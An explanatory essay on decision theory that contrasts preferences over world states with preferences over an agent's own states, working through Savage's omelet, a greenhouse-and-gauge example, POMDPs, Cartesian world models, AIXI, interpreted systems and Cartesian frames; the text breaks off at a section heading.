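# Preferences over an agent's own states and preferences over states of the world

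## What is the difference between preferring a state of the world and preferring a state of oneself?

In decision theory and economics, an agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a person, a dog, a robot or a corporation. Theories of choice describe an agent partly by its preferences, which can be about the world or about the agent itself. A woman who lives by a river may prefer that the river be clean. She may also prefer to see clean water from her window, or to stay healthy while drinking it. The river being clean is a state of the world, while seeing clean water and being healthy are states of herself. These usually go together because she sees the river and drinks from it. But if the river were dirty, a painted screen could still show her clean water, and bottled water could keep her healthy.

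Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it with an omelet. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, has a husband walk into the kitchen after his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. He offers to finish the job. A sixth egg lies unbroken on the side, and for some reason it must go into the omelet or go to waste. He can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away unopened. The egg is good or rotten, and he doesn't know which. Three acts and two states of the egg give six consequences:

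| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later wrote a paper about this table. Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, called it the only example in the book that "made Bayesian decision theory respectable", Bayesian decision theory being the kind that represents an agent's uncertainty by probabilities. (He overstated a little: a businessman thinking of buying property turns up a few pages later.)

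Savage defines the *world* as the object the person is concerned about, which here is a single egg. A *state* of the world is a description of that object that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is "anything that may happen to the person". An *act* is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. "Break into bowl", for example, assigns a six-egg omelet to the good egg and a ruined breakfast to the rotten one. Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state.

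The husband may not know what his acts lead to. For example, he may not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet. Savage handled this by including that ignorance in the states, which gives four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one bad egg spoils an omelet. Once the states are detailed enough, each act has one definite consequence in each state, and all the uncertainty is about which state obtains. In the resulting framework, as Briggs's lecture notes on *Causal Decision Theory* summarize it, preferences rank acts, probabilities attach to states, and intrinsic value (the value a thing has for its own sake) attaches to outcomes.

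Savage then remarked that consequences might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". On that view, people assign probabilities to the world and value only to what happens to them. But the bottom row of his own table doesn't fit the remark very well. In that row, the husband throws the egg away without opening it. Whether it was good or rotten, he eats the same five-egg omelet, has the same dishes to wash, and never finds out which it was. He also has the same number of eggs left, since an egg that stays out of the omelet goes to waste anyway. Yet Savage lists two different consequences, which differ only in whether the egg in the bin was good.

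### Three meanings of "a state of oneself"

The puzzle about the bottom row goes away once we distinguish three meanings of "state of the person", because only one of them allows the row to have two entries.

In the narrowest sense, an agent's state is an observation or a memory, and computer scientists tend to start with this sense. In *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, an agent receives *percepts*, which are signals from its sensors, and its memory is all the information it has kept from earlier times. Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes observations, the agent's internal states, and the states of the environment, and allows preferences over any of them. If an agent state is an observation or a memory, the husband who throws the egg away ends up in one state, not two.

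An agent's state can also mean its personal circumstances, such as its health, its income and what it eats. This is closer to what economists mean when they describe a consumer by the goods she consumes. Circumstances include more than what the agent observes. A tumour that causes no symptoms makes a person less healthy without changing anything she sees, feels or remembers, so a preference for being healthy differs from a preference for feeling healthy. It is harder to say which facts count as an agent's circumstances. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism treats a desire for one's own pleasure as clearly about oneself and a desire for the welfare of others as clearly not, but concedes that the general criterion is controversial. People disagree, for instance, about whether something bad has happened to a person whose friend despises him but hides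 it perfectly. A modeller who uses this notion therefore has to list what counts. On any ordinary list, the husband's bottom row still holds only one state, since his breakfast and his chores are the same.

Savage's notion is much wider than either. He said the consequences for a person can include money, life, health and the approval of friends, but also the well-being of others, the will of God, and anything else the person might care about. On this notion, a good egg in the bin can be part of the husband's state, provided he minds wasting good eggs.

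The wide notion of a state of oneself removes almost all of the contrast between preferring such a state and preferring a state of the world. Suppose someone wants a river they will never visit to be clean. The clean river can also be described as a state of that person: "being someone in whose world that river is clean". Every state of the world can be redescribed in this way and given the same value under the new description, so any ranking of states of the world can be reworded as a ranking of states of the person. The claim that people care only about their own states is then true of everyone, however selfless, and therefore gives no information about what anyone cares about.

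The same move appears in the debate over psychological egoism, the doctrine that people always pursue their own interest. In an example discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the egoist replies that a soldier must have been pursuing his own interest because he did what he most wanted to do. But if a person's interest is the satisfaction of all her preferences, whatever they are about, the doctrine is trivially true, and egoists meant to make a claim that observation could refute. The reply relies on the fact that a preference always belongs to someone. A woman's wish for a clean river is a state of hers, but it is still a wish about the river.

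Savage's wide notion still suits a theory of consistent choice, which has to accommodate whatever the person cares about and would be worse if it ruled out caring about others. Dietrich, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, describes the framework's ideal as one in which outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters and states capture everything that influences the outcomes of actions. The contrast is only *nearly* empty under the wide notion because some facts about the world are left out of the consequences. The colour of the sixth egg's shell, for example, is not part of any consequence in the table, because the husband doesn't care about it. But the notion separates only the things that matter to the person from the things that don't, and both sorts can be anywhere in the world.

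The two narrow notions are more useful because the claim that an agent cares only about its own state, in either sense, can be false. If an agent's preferences are only about its observations, it must be indifferent between two states of the world that give it the same observations. The same holds for personal circumstances. A husband who cares only about his breakfast and his chores must rank the two entries in the bottom row equally. A husband who would rather not destroy good eggs, even ones he will never know about, ranks them differently, and no description of what he sees or eats can represent that preference. So an *agent state* is a description of the agent itself in one of the two narrow senses, and anyone who uses the term should specify which.

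In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig argue for judging an agent by the state of the world. Their *performance measure* scores the sequence of states that the agent's environment goes through, and they stress that they mean "environment states, not agent states". If success were the agent's own opinion of how well it had done, they argue, an agent could be perfectly rational just by persuading itself that it had done well. They compare this to people who fail to win a Nobel Prize and decide that they never wanted one. This is a good argument against scoring an agent by its opinions, and it probably also applies to some kinds of observation. It is much weaker against scoring an agent by its personal circumstances, such as its health, because believing that one is healthy does not cure an illness. Russell and Norvig are also advising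 designers on what to reward, which leaves open what an agent could coherently want.

### Utility, link, history and policy

A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each item in some list, so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers. *Expected* utility is the average of the numbers, with each one weighted by its probability. For an act *a* in Savage's framework, with P(*s*) for the probability of state *s* and *a*(*s*) for the consequence of the act in that state,

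EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*(*s*)), summed over all states *s*.

In *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, Briggs assigns probabilities and utilities to the omelet example, replacing the saucer with a second bowl and dropping the option of throwing the egg away. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the same bowl is worth 5 if it is good and −1 if it is rotten. Using a new bowl is worth 4 if the egg is good, slightly less than 5 because of the extra dish, and 3 if it is rotten. The expected utility of the same bowl is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8, and that of the new bowl is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8, so the cook is indifferent. If the egg were good with probability 0.9, the expected utilities would be 4.4 for the same bowl and 3.9 for the new one, and he should use the same bowl.

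Whether the cook cares about the world or about himself depends on what the utility function assigns numbers to, not on the numbers themselves. A *world-state preference* is a ranking given by a utility function over world states, and an *agent-state preference* is a ranking given by a utility function over the agent's own states. Both functions represent what the agent wants. Jeffrey's framework, as Briggs describes it, has no separate lists of states and consequences, and preferences rank sets of possible worlds. "The river is clean" is one such set and "she is healthy" is another, so the question about an agent becomes which differences between worlds it cares about.

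The word "state" has two meanings here. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that states in Savage's framework describe matters outside the agent's control. In his omelet example, the egg is good or rotten before anyone touches it. A *world state*, by contrast, is a full description of the environment within a model, and an action can change it. When the husband breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, the world state of the kitchen changes, but the Savage state is still "rotten".

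The *link* is the function, or table of probabilities, by which a world state produces an agent state. Eyesight and digestion are both parts of a link. When each world state produces exactly one agent state, the link is a function. Often it isn't, because, as Poole and Mackworth note, sensors can be noisy, unreliable or broken. The link is then a table of how probable each agent state is in each world state. An agent with a world-state preference needs to predict only how its action will affect the world, while an agent with an agent-state preference must also predict how the resulting world will affect its own state.

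Describing agents that act more than once requires two more terms. A *history* is the full sequence of an agent's past actions and observations. Few agents keep all of it. Poole and Mackworth describe a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It checks the price and stock every day, and buys four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are left and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. If fewer than a dozen are left, it buys a dozen at any price, and otherwise it buys nothing. The history is every price, stock level and order so far, but a simplified version of the program needs to remember only a running estimate of the average price. Its agent state, in the sense of an observation or memory, is that estimate together with today's price and stock.

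The buying rule is a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each agent state. Savage treated the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. If a spoiled omelet would raise the question of what else to have for breakfast, then "break into bowl" is short for several acts. One of them is to break the egg into the bowl and have toast if the omelet is spoiled. He admitted that nobody could choose a policy for an entire life in this way, or even for a picnic or a game of chess, and thought people have to apply the idea to small, artificially isolated problems.

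### The greenhouse

A small problem of that sort can show both kinds of preference. A greenhouse keeper can turn a heater on or leave it off. The room is then either warm or cold, and is more likely to be warm if the heater is on. The keeper doesn't go inside, but a gauge on the outer wall shows "warm" or "cold". The gauge is correct with probability 0.9, whether the room is warm or cold.

The world state is the room's temperature. The agent state is an observation, the reading the keeper sees, and the gauge links the two states. Two people might hold the job. The *room keeper* wants a warm room, and the *gauge keeper* wants a warm reading. Each values the warm outcome at 1 and the cold one at 0.

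| Room | Gauge shows | Probability of this reading in this room | Worth to the room keeper | Worth to the gauge keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | "warm" | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| warm | "cold" | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| cold | "warm" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| cold | "cold" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The keepers disagree only in the two middle rows, where the gauge is wrong. The room keeper has a world-state preference, since the reading doesn't affect her score, and the gauge keeper has an agent-state preference. Poole and Mackworth give a similar example in *Agents*, a section from the first edition of their textbook, where a thermostat controls a heater. They ascribe to it a preference for keeping the people in the room at a pleasant temperature, although it arguably doesn't know that it has one. The thermostat is a room keeper if one treats its designer's purpose as its own.

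Savage's scheme can also describe the greenhouse, but it uses the word "state" differently. The temperature can't be a state in his sense, because it depends partly on what the keeper does. A Savage state would have to settle three things the keeper doesn't control: whether the room would be warm with the heater on, whether it would be warm with the heater off, and whether the gauge is right tonight. That makes eight states. In one of them, the room would be warm only with the heater on, and the gauge is wrong. Turning the heater on would then give a warm room and a "cold" reading, while leaving it off would give a cold room and a "warm" reading. If the keepers knew they were in that state, the room keeper would turn the heater on and the gauge keeper would leave it off.

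## How do formal models place a world between actions and states?

Savage's scheme is inconvenient for modeling an agent that acts repeatedly, because the agent can't change the scheme's states. After a robot moves a box, for example, it must choose its next action with the box in a new place. Models of such agents therefore include a world with its own state. The agent's actions change that state, and the state produces what the agent observes.

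Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a bare version of this arrangement. Their environment has a set of states, a starting state and two functions. The *transition function* f_e takes the current action and the current state and returns the next state. The *perceptual filter* f_p takes a state and returns what the agent perceives in it. The agent is a function from all its percepts so far to an action. With X for the state, A for the action and O for the percept, one step looks like this:

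X(t + 1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)), and then O(t + 1) = f_p(X(t + 1)).

The action does not appear in the second equation, so it can affect the agent's next percept only by changing the state of the environment. The perceptual filter is the simplest form of the link, a function with no noise.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, adds probabilities and a goal. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the world got there. As *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sets it out, a POMDP has seven components:

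- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to each pair of a state and an action;
- a set of observations;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s′), the chance of observation *o* when the new state is *s′*;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

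In one step, the agent takes an action *a* in state *s* and receives the reward R(s, a). The world moves to some state *s′*, and the agent receives an observation that depends on *s′*. The best policy maximizes the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from 0.

The agent never receives the state itself, so it has to work with its *belief state*, the probabilities it assigns to the world states given its history. If *b* is the old belief state, then after action *a* and observation *o* the new one is

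b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states *s*, and P(o) is the total probability of that observation, which makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the greenhouse keeper knows that the room is cold and turns on the heater, which warms a cold room with probability 0.6. The gauge, which is right nine times in ten, then shows "warm". The chance of a warm room with a "warm" reading was 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance of a cold room with a "warm" reading was 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. She should now think that the room is warm with probability 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.93. If the gauge had shown "cold", the figure would be 0.06 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.14.

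*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes two extremes, and POMDPs cover everything between them. At one extreme, the agent learns the exact state at every step. At the other, it gets the same empty observation whatever happens and can only predict the effects of its actions.

In a POMDP, the utility function is the reward function, which takes a state and an action as inputs. It can directly represent the room keeper's preference about the temperature, but not the gauge keeper's preference about the reading, because a reading is neither a state nor an action. A modeller can get around this by including the latest reading in the state alongside the temperature, and basing the reward on the reading. But then the "state of the environment" contains part of the agent's experience, and we can no longer tell from the reward function's inputs whether the agent cares about the world or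 about itself.

### Cartesian world models

Xu and Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps these things apart. "Cartesian" alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body, and here it means a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. There are environment states on one side (E) and internal states of the agent on the other (I). Only actions (A) and observations (O) cross the boundary. Four maps join the pieces:

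- *observe* gives the probability of each observation in each environment state, as a camera does;
- *orient* gives the probability of each internal state after an observation, and covers interpretation and memory;
- *decide* chooses an action in each internal state;
- *execute* gives the probability of each new environment state after an action.

A Cartesian world model is the tuple (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute). It describes the problem the agent faces, so it leaves out *decide*, which is the agent's solution. It also leaves out reward and discounting, which makes it a POMDP with internal states but no goal.

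If the environment is in state *e* and the agent is in internal state *i*, one step goes as follows:

1. The agent picks an action: a = decide(i).
2. The environment moves to a new state *e′*, drawn from execute(e, a).
3. The agent receives an observation *o*, drawn from observe(e′, a).
4. The agent enters a new internal state *i′*, drawn from orient(o, i).

In the third step, the observation can depend on the action as well as the new state, which helps when the action is something like pointing a camera. In the fourth, the new internal state can depend on the old one, so the agent can remember things. The link between the world and the agent's memory therefore has two parts, *observe* and *orient*, and either can fail while the other works.

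A utility function can be defined over any of the four kinds of object. An *environment-based* agent values states of the environment. The standard example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. An *observation-based* agent values what it observes, like a game-playing program that values seeing a high score on the screen. An *internal-based* agent values its own internal states, like a person who cares only about being happy. An *action-based* agent values what it does, regardless of the results. Xu and Hubinger's example is "twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and wants only to twitch. In the terms used so far, the environment-based agent has a world-state preference, the observation-based and internal-based agents have agent-state preferences in the narrowest sense of "agent state", and the action-based agent has neither kind of preference.

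A utility function can also cover more than one kind of object. Someone who wants the world to go well and also wants to be happy has a utility function over both E and I. Four kinds of object have fifteen non-empty combinations, so there are fifteen types. The utility function may also take the time step as an input, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of its utilities over all steps. The agent is as short-sighted as possible if only the first step counts, but will give up something now for more later if all steps count about equally.

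Xu and Hubinger also consider agents that value the maps themselves. Such an agent might want its *decide* map to be the one a human overseer would most approve of. In the basic model, a preference about *observe*, *orient* or *execute* would not affect the agent's choices, because the agent controls only *decide* and cannot change the other three maps.

Any POMDP can be converted into a Cartesian world model with a utility function. The POMDP's belief states become the internal states, *orient* becomes the rule for updating beliefs, and the utility of an environment state and an action at time *t* is R(e, a) × γᵗ. Xu and Hubinger argue that the reverse conversion can fail. A POMDP has infinitely many belief states, since any distribution over world states can be one, while the agent in a Cartesian world model may have only a few possible memories. They call this "basically a technicality".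 That may be true for predicting behaviour, but the difference matters more for describing preferences, because none of a POMDP's seven components is an internal state that a utility function could value.

### The greenhouse in full

To write the greenhouse as a Cartesian world model, we also need to specify the keeper's memory and the full effect of the heater, which depends on whether the room is already warm. Suppose the keeper checks the gauge once after each action and later remembers the reading correctly 19 times in 20.

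| Component | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| E, environment states | room warm, room cold |
| O, observations | gauge shows "warm", gauge shows "cold" |
| I, internal states | remembers "warm", remembers "cold" |
| A, actions | heater on, heater off |
| execute | with the heater on, a warm room is warm at the next step with probability 0.9 and a cold room with probability 0.6; with the heater off, the figures are 0.4 and 0.1 |
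| observe | the reading matches the room with probability 0.9 |
| orient | the memory matches the reading with probability 0.95 |

Say the room is cold and the keeper turns the heater on. The room becomes warm with probability 0.6. The gauge shows "warm" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. She remembers "warm" with probability 0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.572. If she leaves the heater off, the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.212.

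Four keepers, one for each basic type of utility function, would score the two actions as follows. Each keeper gives an action 1 if she has what she wants after one step, and 0 otherwise.

| Keeper | What she wants | Type | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room keeper | a warm room | environment-based | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| gauge keeper | a "warm" reading | observation-based | 0.580 | 0.180 |
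| memory keeper | to remember "warm" | internal-based | 0.572 | 0.212 |
| switch keeper | to have turned the heater on | action-based | 1 | 0 |

All four keepers turn the heater on, but by different margins. The heater's advantage is 0.5 for the room keeper, 0.4 for the gauge keeper and 0.36 for the memory keeper. The gauge multiplies the advantage by 0.8, the difference between its chance of showing "warm" in a warm room and in a cold one. Memory multiplies it by a further 0.9 for the same reason. The switch keeper can work out her scores without knowing anything about rooms or gauges.

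The best *decide* map for every keeper is to turn the heater on regardless of what she remembers, because fuel costs nothing in this model and the heater always makes a warm room more likely. If fuel cost something, the room keeper's memory would help her judge whether the heater was worth running.

### Histories without a world state

Some models have no state of the environment. The best known is the one behind AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. At each step, AIXI outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Both are then added to the history of actions and percepts. The environment is only a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given that history and the latest action.

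AIXI is a formal model of an agent in an unknown environment. The agent weighs every computable environment, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. (No computer could run AIXI exactly, because the calculation includes every possible program.) Its utility function is defined over the rewards in its percepts. A natural generalization defines utility over the whole history, including the observations and the agent's own actions.

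We can always turn a model with hidden states into a history-based model by averaging over the states. Suppose the keeper knows that the room starts cold, turns the heater on and sees "warm". She then believes with probability of about 0.93 that the room is warm, and if she leaves the heater on, the next reading will be "warm" with probability 0.80. If the first reading had been "cold", that probability would be 0.61. The history-based model contains only probabilities of readings, such as 0.80 and 0.61. The first reading still helps to predict the second, but the model doesn't include a room temperature to explain why.

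In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a paper on training AI systems to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define an environment with hidden states, dynamics and a rule for observations. They then define its *interaction kernel*, the probability of the next observation and feedback signal given the history and the latest action. They point out that two environments can have different hidden states and different internal code but the same kernel, in which case nothing the agent does will distinguish them.

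The greenhouse has a twin of this kind. In the twin, the room starts warm instead of cold, the switch marked "heater" runs a cooler, and the labels on the gauge are swapped. Because warm and cold are reversed throughout, every sequence of actions leads to every sequence of readings with the same probability as in the original. The gauge keeper has no reason to care which greenhouse she is in, and turns the switch on in both. The room keeper should turn it on in the original and leave it off in the twin. Her preference can't be written as a utility function in the history-based model without some further assumption about what lies behind the gauge, because the model treats the two greenhouses as one environment. AIXI's candidate programs don't supply that assumption by themselves. One of them may well track a room temperature to predict the readings, but AIXI's utility function takes only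 the rewards as input.

### When several agents act at once

So far only the keeper has been able to change the greenhouse. Suppose a gardener now controls a vent in the roof, and the room ends up warm if the heater is on and the vent is closed, and cold otherwise. If the keeper turns the heater on in a cold room, the next state is warm if the gardener closes the vent and cold if she opens it. So "turn the heater on" is not a function from states of the room to states of the room, because a function returns one output for each input.

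Early formal work treated actions as functions from situations to situations. In the *situation calculus*, a logical language from a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Hayes, Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action *a* in situation *s*. Lin and Shoham (1992) thought this was lopsided because situations are rich, with many facts true or false in each, while actions are bare primitives. To allow for several things happening at once, they introduced *global actions* alongside the primitive ones.

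Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, argues that the functional view fails once agents can act simultaneously. In one example, Joe may never miss a basketball shot when he plays alone, but may miss when Ray defends the basket. In another, Ray can't lift a couch alone but can lift it with Joe.

Having the agents take turns, as traffic lights make drivers do, would let each action start from the state the previous one left behind, so it could be a function again. Werner rejects this because some actions work only if they happen together. Someone who needs both hands to lift a heavy vase can't lift it with one hand and then the other. In a similar example from *Reasoning About Action and Change*, lifting both sides of a table at once keeps it level, but lifting one side and then the other spills a glass of water standing on it.

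Formal models usually have the world change through a *joint action*, which lists one action for each agent. The transition function takes the joint action and the current state and returns the next state. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (2011) uses "joint actions" to "define state transitions", and it lets an action have different effects depending on what else is happening. For example, lifting the left side of a table could have one clause for when someone also lifts the right side, in which case a glass on the table stays put, and another for when nobody does. The joint action and the state together determine which clause applies. Werner prefers a more elaborate solution, in which each moment contains a branching tree of tiny choices by all the agents, and each complete path through the tree leads to one next state.

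The argument is right about the room but needs a qualification. Suppose the gardener follows a fixed rule, such as closing the vent whenever she last felt cold. If the state includes her memory as well as the temperature, the state determines what she will do, and the keeper's action is a function from states to states. Fixing the gardener's rule treats her as part of nature. *Multiagent Framework*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, recommends this for agents that don't act strategically but advises against it for those that do, since one might coordinate or negotiate with them. An agent's action therefore has a single result only under an assumption about what the others do.

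A shared world also keeps the agents' own states consistent. Suppose we instead calculated each person's next observation from her own action alone. The keeper might feel a warm room because she turned on the heater, while the gardener, standing in the same place, feels a cold one because she opened the vent. With a shared world, the two actions together determine the room's temperature, and both people then feel that temperature.

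### Interpreted systems

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses a model of this kind, the *interpreted system*, to study what people and computers in a group know. Each agent has a *local state*, which holds all the information the agent has. The environment's state holds everything else that matters. A *global state* is a list (s_e, s₁, …, s_n), with s_e for the environment and one entry for each of *n* agents. The system is called "interpreted" because it also specifies which basic statements are true in each global state.

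The environment acts alongside the agents, so a joint action is a list (a_e, a₁, …, a_n). The transition function τ turns each joint action into a rule for changing global states. One step is

τ(a_e, a₁, …, a_n)(s_e, s₁, …, s_n) = (s′_e, s′₁, …, s′_n).

Each agent follows a *protocol*, which gives the actions it may take in each of its local states. A protocol that allows exactly one action in each local state is a policy. An agent's actions can depend only on its own local state, not on the rest of the global state. The agents therefore choose separately, but their choices take effect together. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) uses the same framework to study how information spreads among computers.

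The environment's actions can cancel an agent's. In one of the message-passing systems that Fagin and colleagues describe, the environment's action at each step determines whether each computer can act. If computer 1 tries to send a message when it isn't allowed to act, nothing happens. For computer 2 to receive the message in the same round, the environment must let computer 1 act and also deliver the message. Messages could instead wait in a buffer until computer 2 fetches them, but Fagin and colleagues chose direct delivery because it was simpler and good enough for their examples.

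In a Cartesian world model, an observation carries information from the environment to the agent. In an interpreted system, the agent's local state is already an entry in the global state, so getting from the global state to the agent's state only requires reading off that entry. The function τ connects an agent to its surroundings by updating all the entries together. "The world" can therefore mean either the environment's state s_e, which includes the temperature of the greenhouse, or the whole global state, which includes everything that actions can change, including the agents' memories.

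Where a modeller puts a fact can change what an agent does. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* shows this with a program that repeats one instruction forever: if you know that *x* is 0, add 1 to *y*. In this framework, an agent *knows* something if it is true at every possible point where the agent has the same local state. If *x* and *y* are both in the agent's local state, the agent always knows whether *x* is 0, and *y* grows whenever *x* is 0. If *x* is in the environment instead, so that the agent sees only *y*, and *x* can start at any value, the agent never knows that *x* is 0. Then *y* stays the same even when *x* is 0. But if *x* is hidden and can only start at 0, the agent knows that *x* is 0 without seeing it, and *y* grows at every step. So what an agent knows depends on which other situations are possible, as well as on its local state.

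The framework uses *specifications*, which are requirements that a program should meet, rather than a utility function. Halpern explains that many of them amount to a set of acceptable *runs*, where a run is the sequence of global states from start to finish. "A bad thing never happens" is one sort of specification, and "a good thing eventually happens" is another. A utility function could replace this yes-or-no test by assigning a number to each run. It could also assign numbers to the environment's states, to one agent's local states or to the global states. In Halpern's example, a group of computers must all eventually settle on the same value. Each computer stores its value in its own local state, so the requirement concerns agreement between local states and doesn't fit the simple contrast between world and self.

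### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames use many of the same words but put the world at the end instead of between actions and states. In *Cartesian Frames* (2021), a frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of acts available to the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and an operation that combines an act with a state. If the agent takes act *a* and the environment is in state *e*, the result is a possible world, a · e = w.

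This closely resembles Savage's framework, with worlds in place of consequences. The greenhouse is a frame with two acts and the same eight Savage states as before. Each world in the table below consists of the room's temperature followed by the gauge reading in quotation marks.

| Warm if heater on? | Warm if heater off? | Gauge right? | World with heater on | World with heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
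| yes | yes | yes | warm, "warm" | warm, "warm" |
| yes | yes | no | warm, "cold" | warm, "cold" |
| yes | no | yes | warm, "warm" | cold, "cold" |
| yes | no | no | warm, "cold" | cold, "warm" |
| no | yes | yes | cold, "cold" | warm, "warm" |
| no | yes | no | cold, "warm" | warm, "cold" |
| no | no | yes | cold, "cold" | cold, "cold" |
| no | no | no | cold, "warm" | cold, "warm" |

A single choice on each side settles the outcome, so anything that unfolds over time must be included in the options and the worlds. For example, an option could be a policy for the whole winter, and a world could be the complete course of that winter.

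A utility function is most naturally defined on W. The room keeper gives 1 to the worlds that begin with "warm", and the gauge keeper gives 1 to those with a "warm" reading. The gauge keeper's preference can be written down only because this W records the reading as well as the temperature. In the frame, the agent has options but no state of its own, and its observations and memories appear only if the modeller includes them in the worlds.

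An act in a frame is a function from environment states to worlds, not from worlds to worlds, so Werner's objection doesn't apply to it. If there is a gardener, her choices about the vent are part of E. To study her as an agent too, we can write a second frame over the same W, in which her choices are the acts and the keeper's are part of the environment.

Garrabrant's framework also offers a way to compare agents. A *morphism* from one frame to another is a pair of functions, one from the first agent's acts to the second agent's acts and the other from the second environment's states to the first environment's states. The first agent's act, combined with the state that the second function returns, must give the same world as the second agent's corresponding act combined with the original state. For example, there is a morphism from the frame of a keeper whose heater is stuck off to the frame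 of one who can choose whether hers is on, because the second keeper can also leave hers off. Cartesian frames are the same objects as *Chu spaces*, which mathematicians had already studied.

The five models compare as follows.

| Model | Explicit world state? | Explicit agent state? | More than one agent? | Where a utility function attaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | yes | observations only; the belief state follows from the history | no | states and actions |
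| Cartesian world model | yes | yes, observations and internal states | no | any combination of environment states, observations, internal states and actions |
| AIXI's interaction model | no | percepts, and the history they form | no | rewards, or whole histories |
| Interpreted system | yes, as one entry of the global state or as the whole of it | yes, a local state for each agent | yes | none built in; it could attach to local states, global states or runs |
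| Cartesian frame | only as an outcome | no, unless the worlds describe it | one per frame, but frames can share the same worlds | possible worlds |

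## When can an agent's states be ranked without mentioning the world?

A utility function whose only input is the agent's own state assigns that state the same number wherever it occurs. The gauge keeper, for example, values a "warm" reading at 1 whether the room is warm or cold. But the value of many things people want depends on the state of the world. Owning an umbrella is worth more in a wet month than in a dry one. In this section, an agent state is a person's circumstances, such as what she owns, and a state of the world is a state in Savage's sense, something outside her control.

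Write u(x, s) for the value of agent state *x* in world state *s*. An agent-state preference stands alone if we can drop the *s* and still predict what the agent will choose. The agent can still care about the world. For example, a woman may want the river to be clean and also prefer tea to coffee. If she prefers tea by the same amount whether the river is clean or dirty, then u(x, s) = v(x) + c(s), where *v* is the value of the drink and *c* is the value of the river's condition. When she chooses between acts that can't affect the river, every act has the same average *c*, so *v* alone ranks them. But suppose she makes her drinks with river water, and prefers coffee when the river is dirty because it hides the taste. Then we can't rank tea and coffee for her without knowing about the river.

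### Savage's third and fourth postulates

Savage started from preferences among acts, so he had to define what it means to prefer one consequence to another. He used *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. A person prefers consequence *x* to consequence *y* if she prefers the act that always yields *x* to the act that always yields *y*.

He also needed preferences "given" an event *B*, where an event is a set of states. To find these, he compared acts that have the same consequences outside *B*, so that only what happens inside *B* can make a difference. An event is *null* if the person is indifferent between all acts given that event, usually because she thinks it practically impossible. With ≿ for "is at least as good as", his third postulate is:

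**P3.** For every event *B* that is not null, x ≿ y given *B* if and only if x ≿ y.

Under P3, learning that an event has happened cannot create, reverse or remove a preference between two consequences. This rules out the preferences of the woman who switches to coffee when the river is dirty.

Savage considered a similar case. A man going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. He prefers the suit, but would buy the racket if he learned that the picnic wouldn't be near water. Savage replied that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach "twiddling a brand-new tennis racket" while the friends swim. Owning a suit or a racket isn't a consequence. He thought that carrying this analysis far enough would remove all such reversals.

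The fourth postulate is about bets. Write xEy for the act that yields *x* if event *E* happens and *y* if it doesn't.

**P4.** If x is better than y, and x′ is better than y′, then xEy ≿ xFy if and only if x′Ey′ ≿ x′Fy′.

Savage assumes that the prize doesn't affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. He gives the example of a man holding a brown egg and a white egg. We ask the man to pick one, offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good, and promise to exchange both eggs for good ones in any case. If he picks the brown egg, Savage infers that the man thinks it more likely to be good, and his pick should not change if the prize drops to a penny. The exchange leaves him with two good eggs whatever happens, so he has no reason to value the dollar more in one case than in another.

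### The man whose wife needs an operation

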